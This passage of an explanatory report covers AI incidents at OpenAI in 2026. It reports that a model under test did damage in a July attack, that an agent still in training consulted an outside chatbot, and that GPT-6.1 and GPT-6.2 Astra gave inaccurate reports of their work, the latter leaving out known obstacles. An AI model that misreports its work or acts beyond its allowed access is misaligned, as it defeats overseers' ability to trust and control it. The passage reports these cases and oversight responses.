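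But a check before release protects only the public, and only from models a company means to sell. The model behind most of the July attack was never going to be released, and it did its damage while OpenAI was testing it. The agent that consulted a chatbot in September was still in training. After that episode, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models and most other work in which they used tools. It resumed training only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

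OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1. In the passages that thezvi quotes, the company says the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of conduct, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1 partly for giving inaccurate reports, and it judged this smaller fault acceptable. No law or outside body set the standard for either decision.
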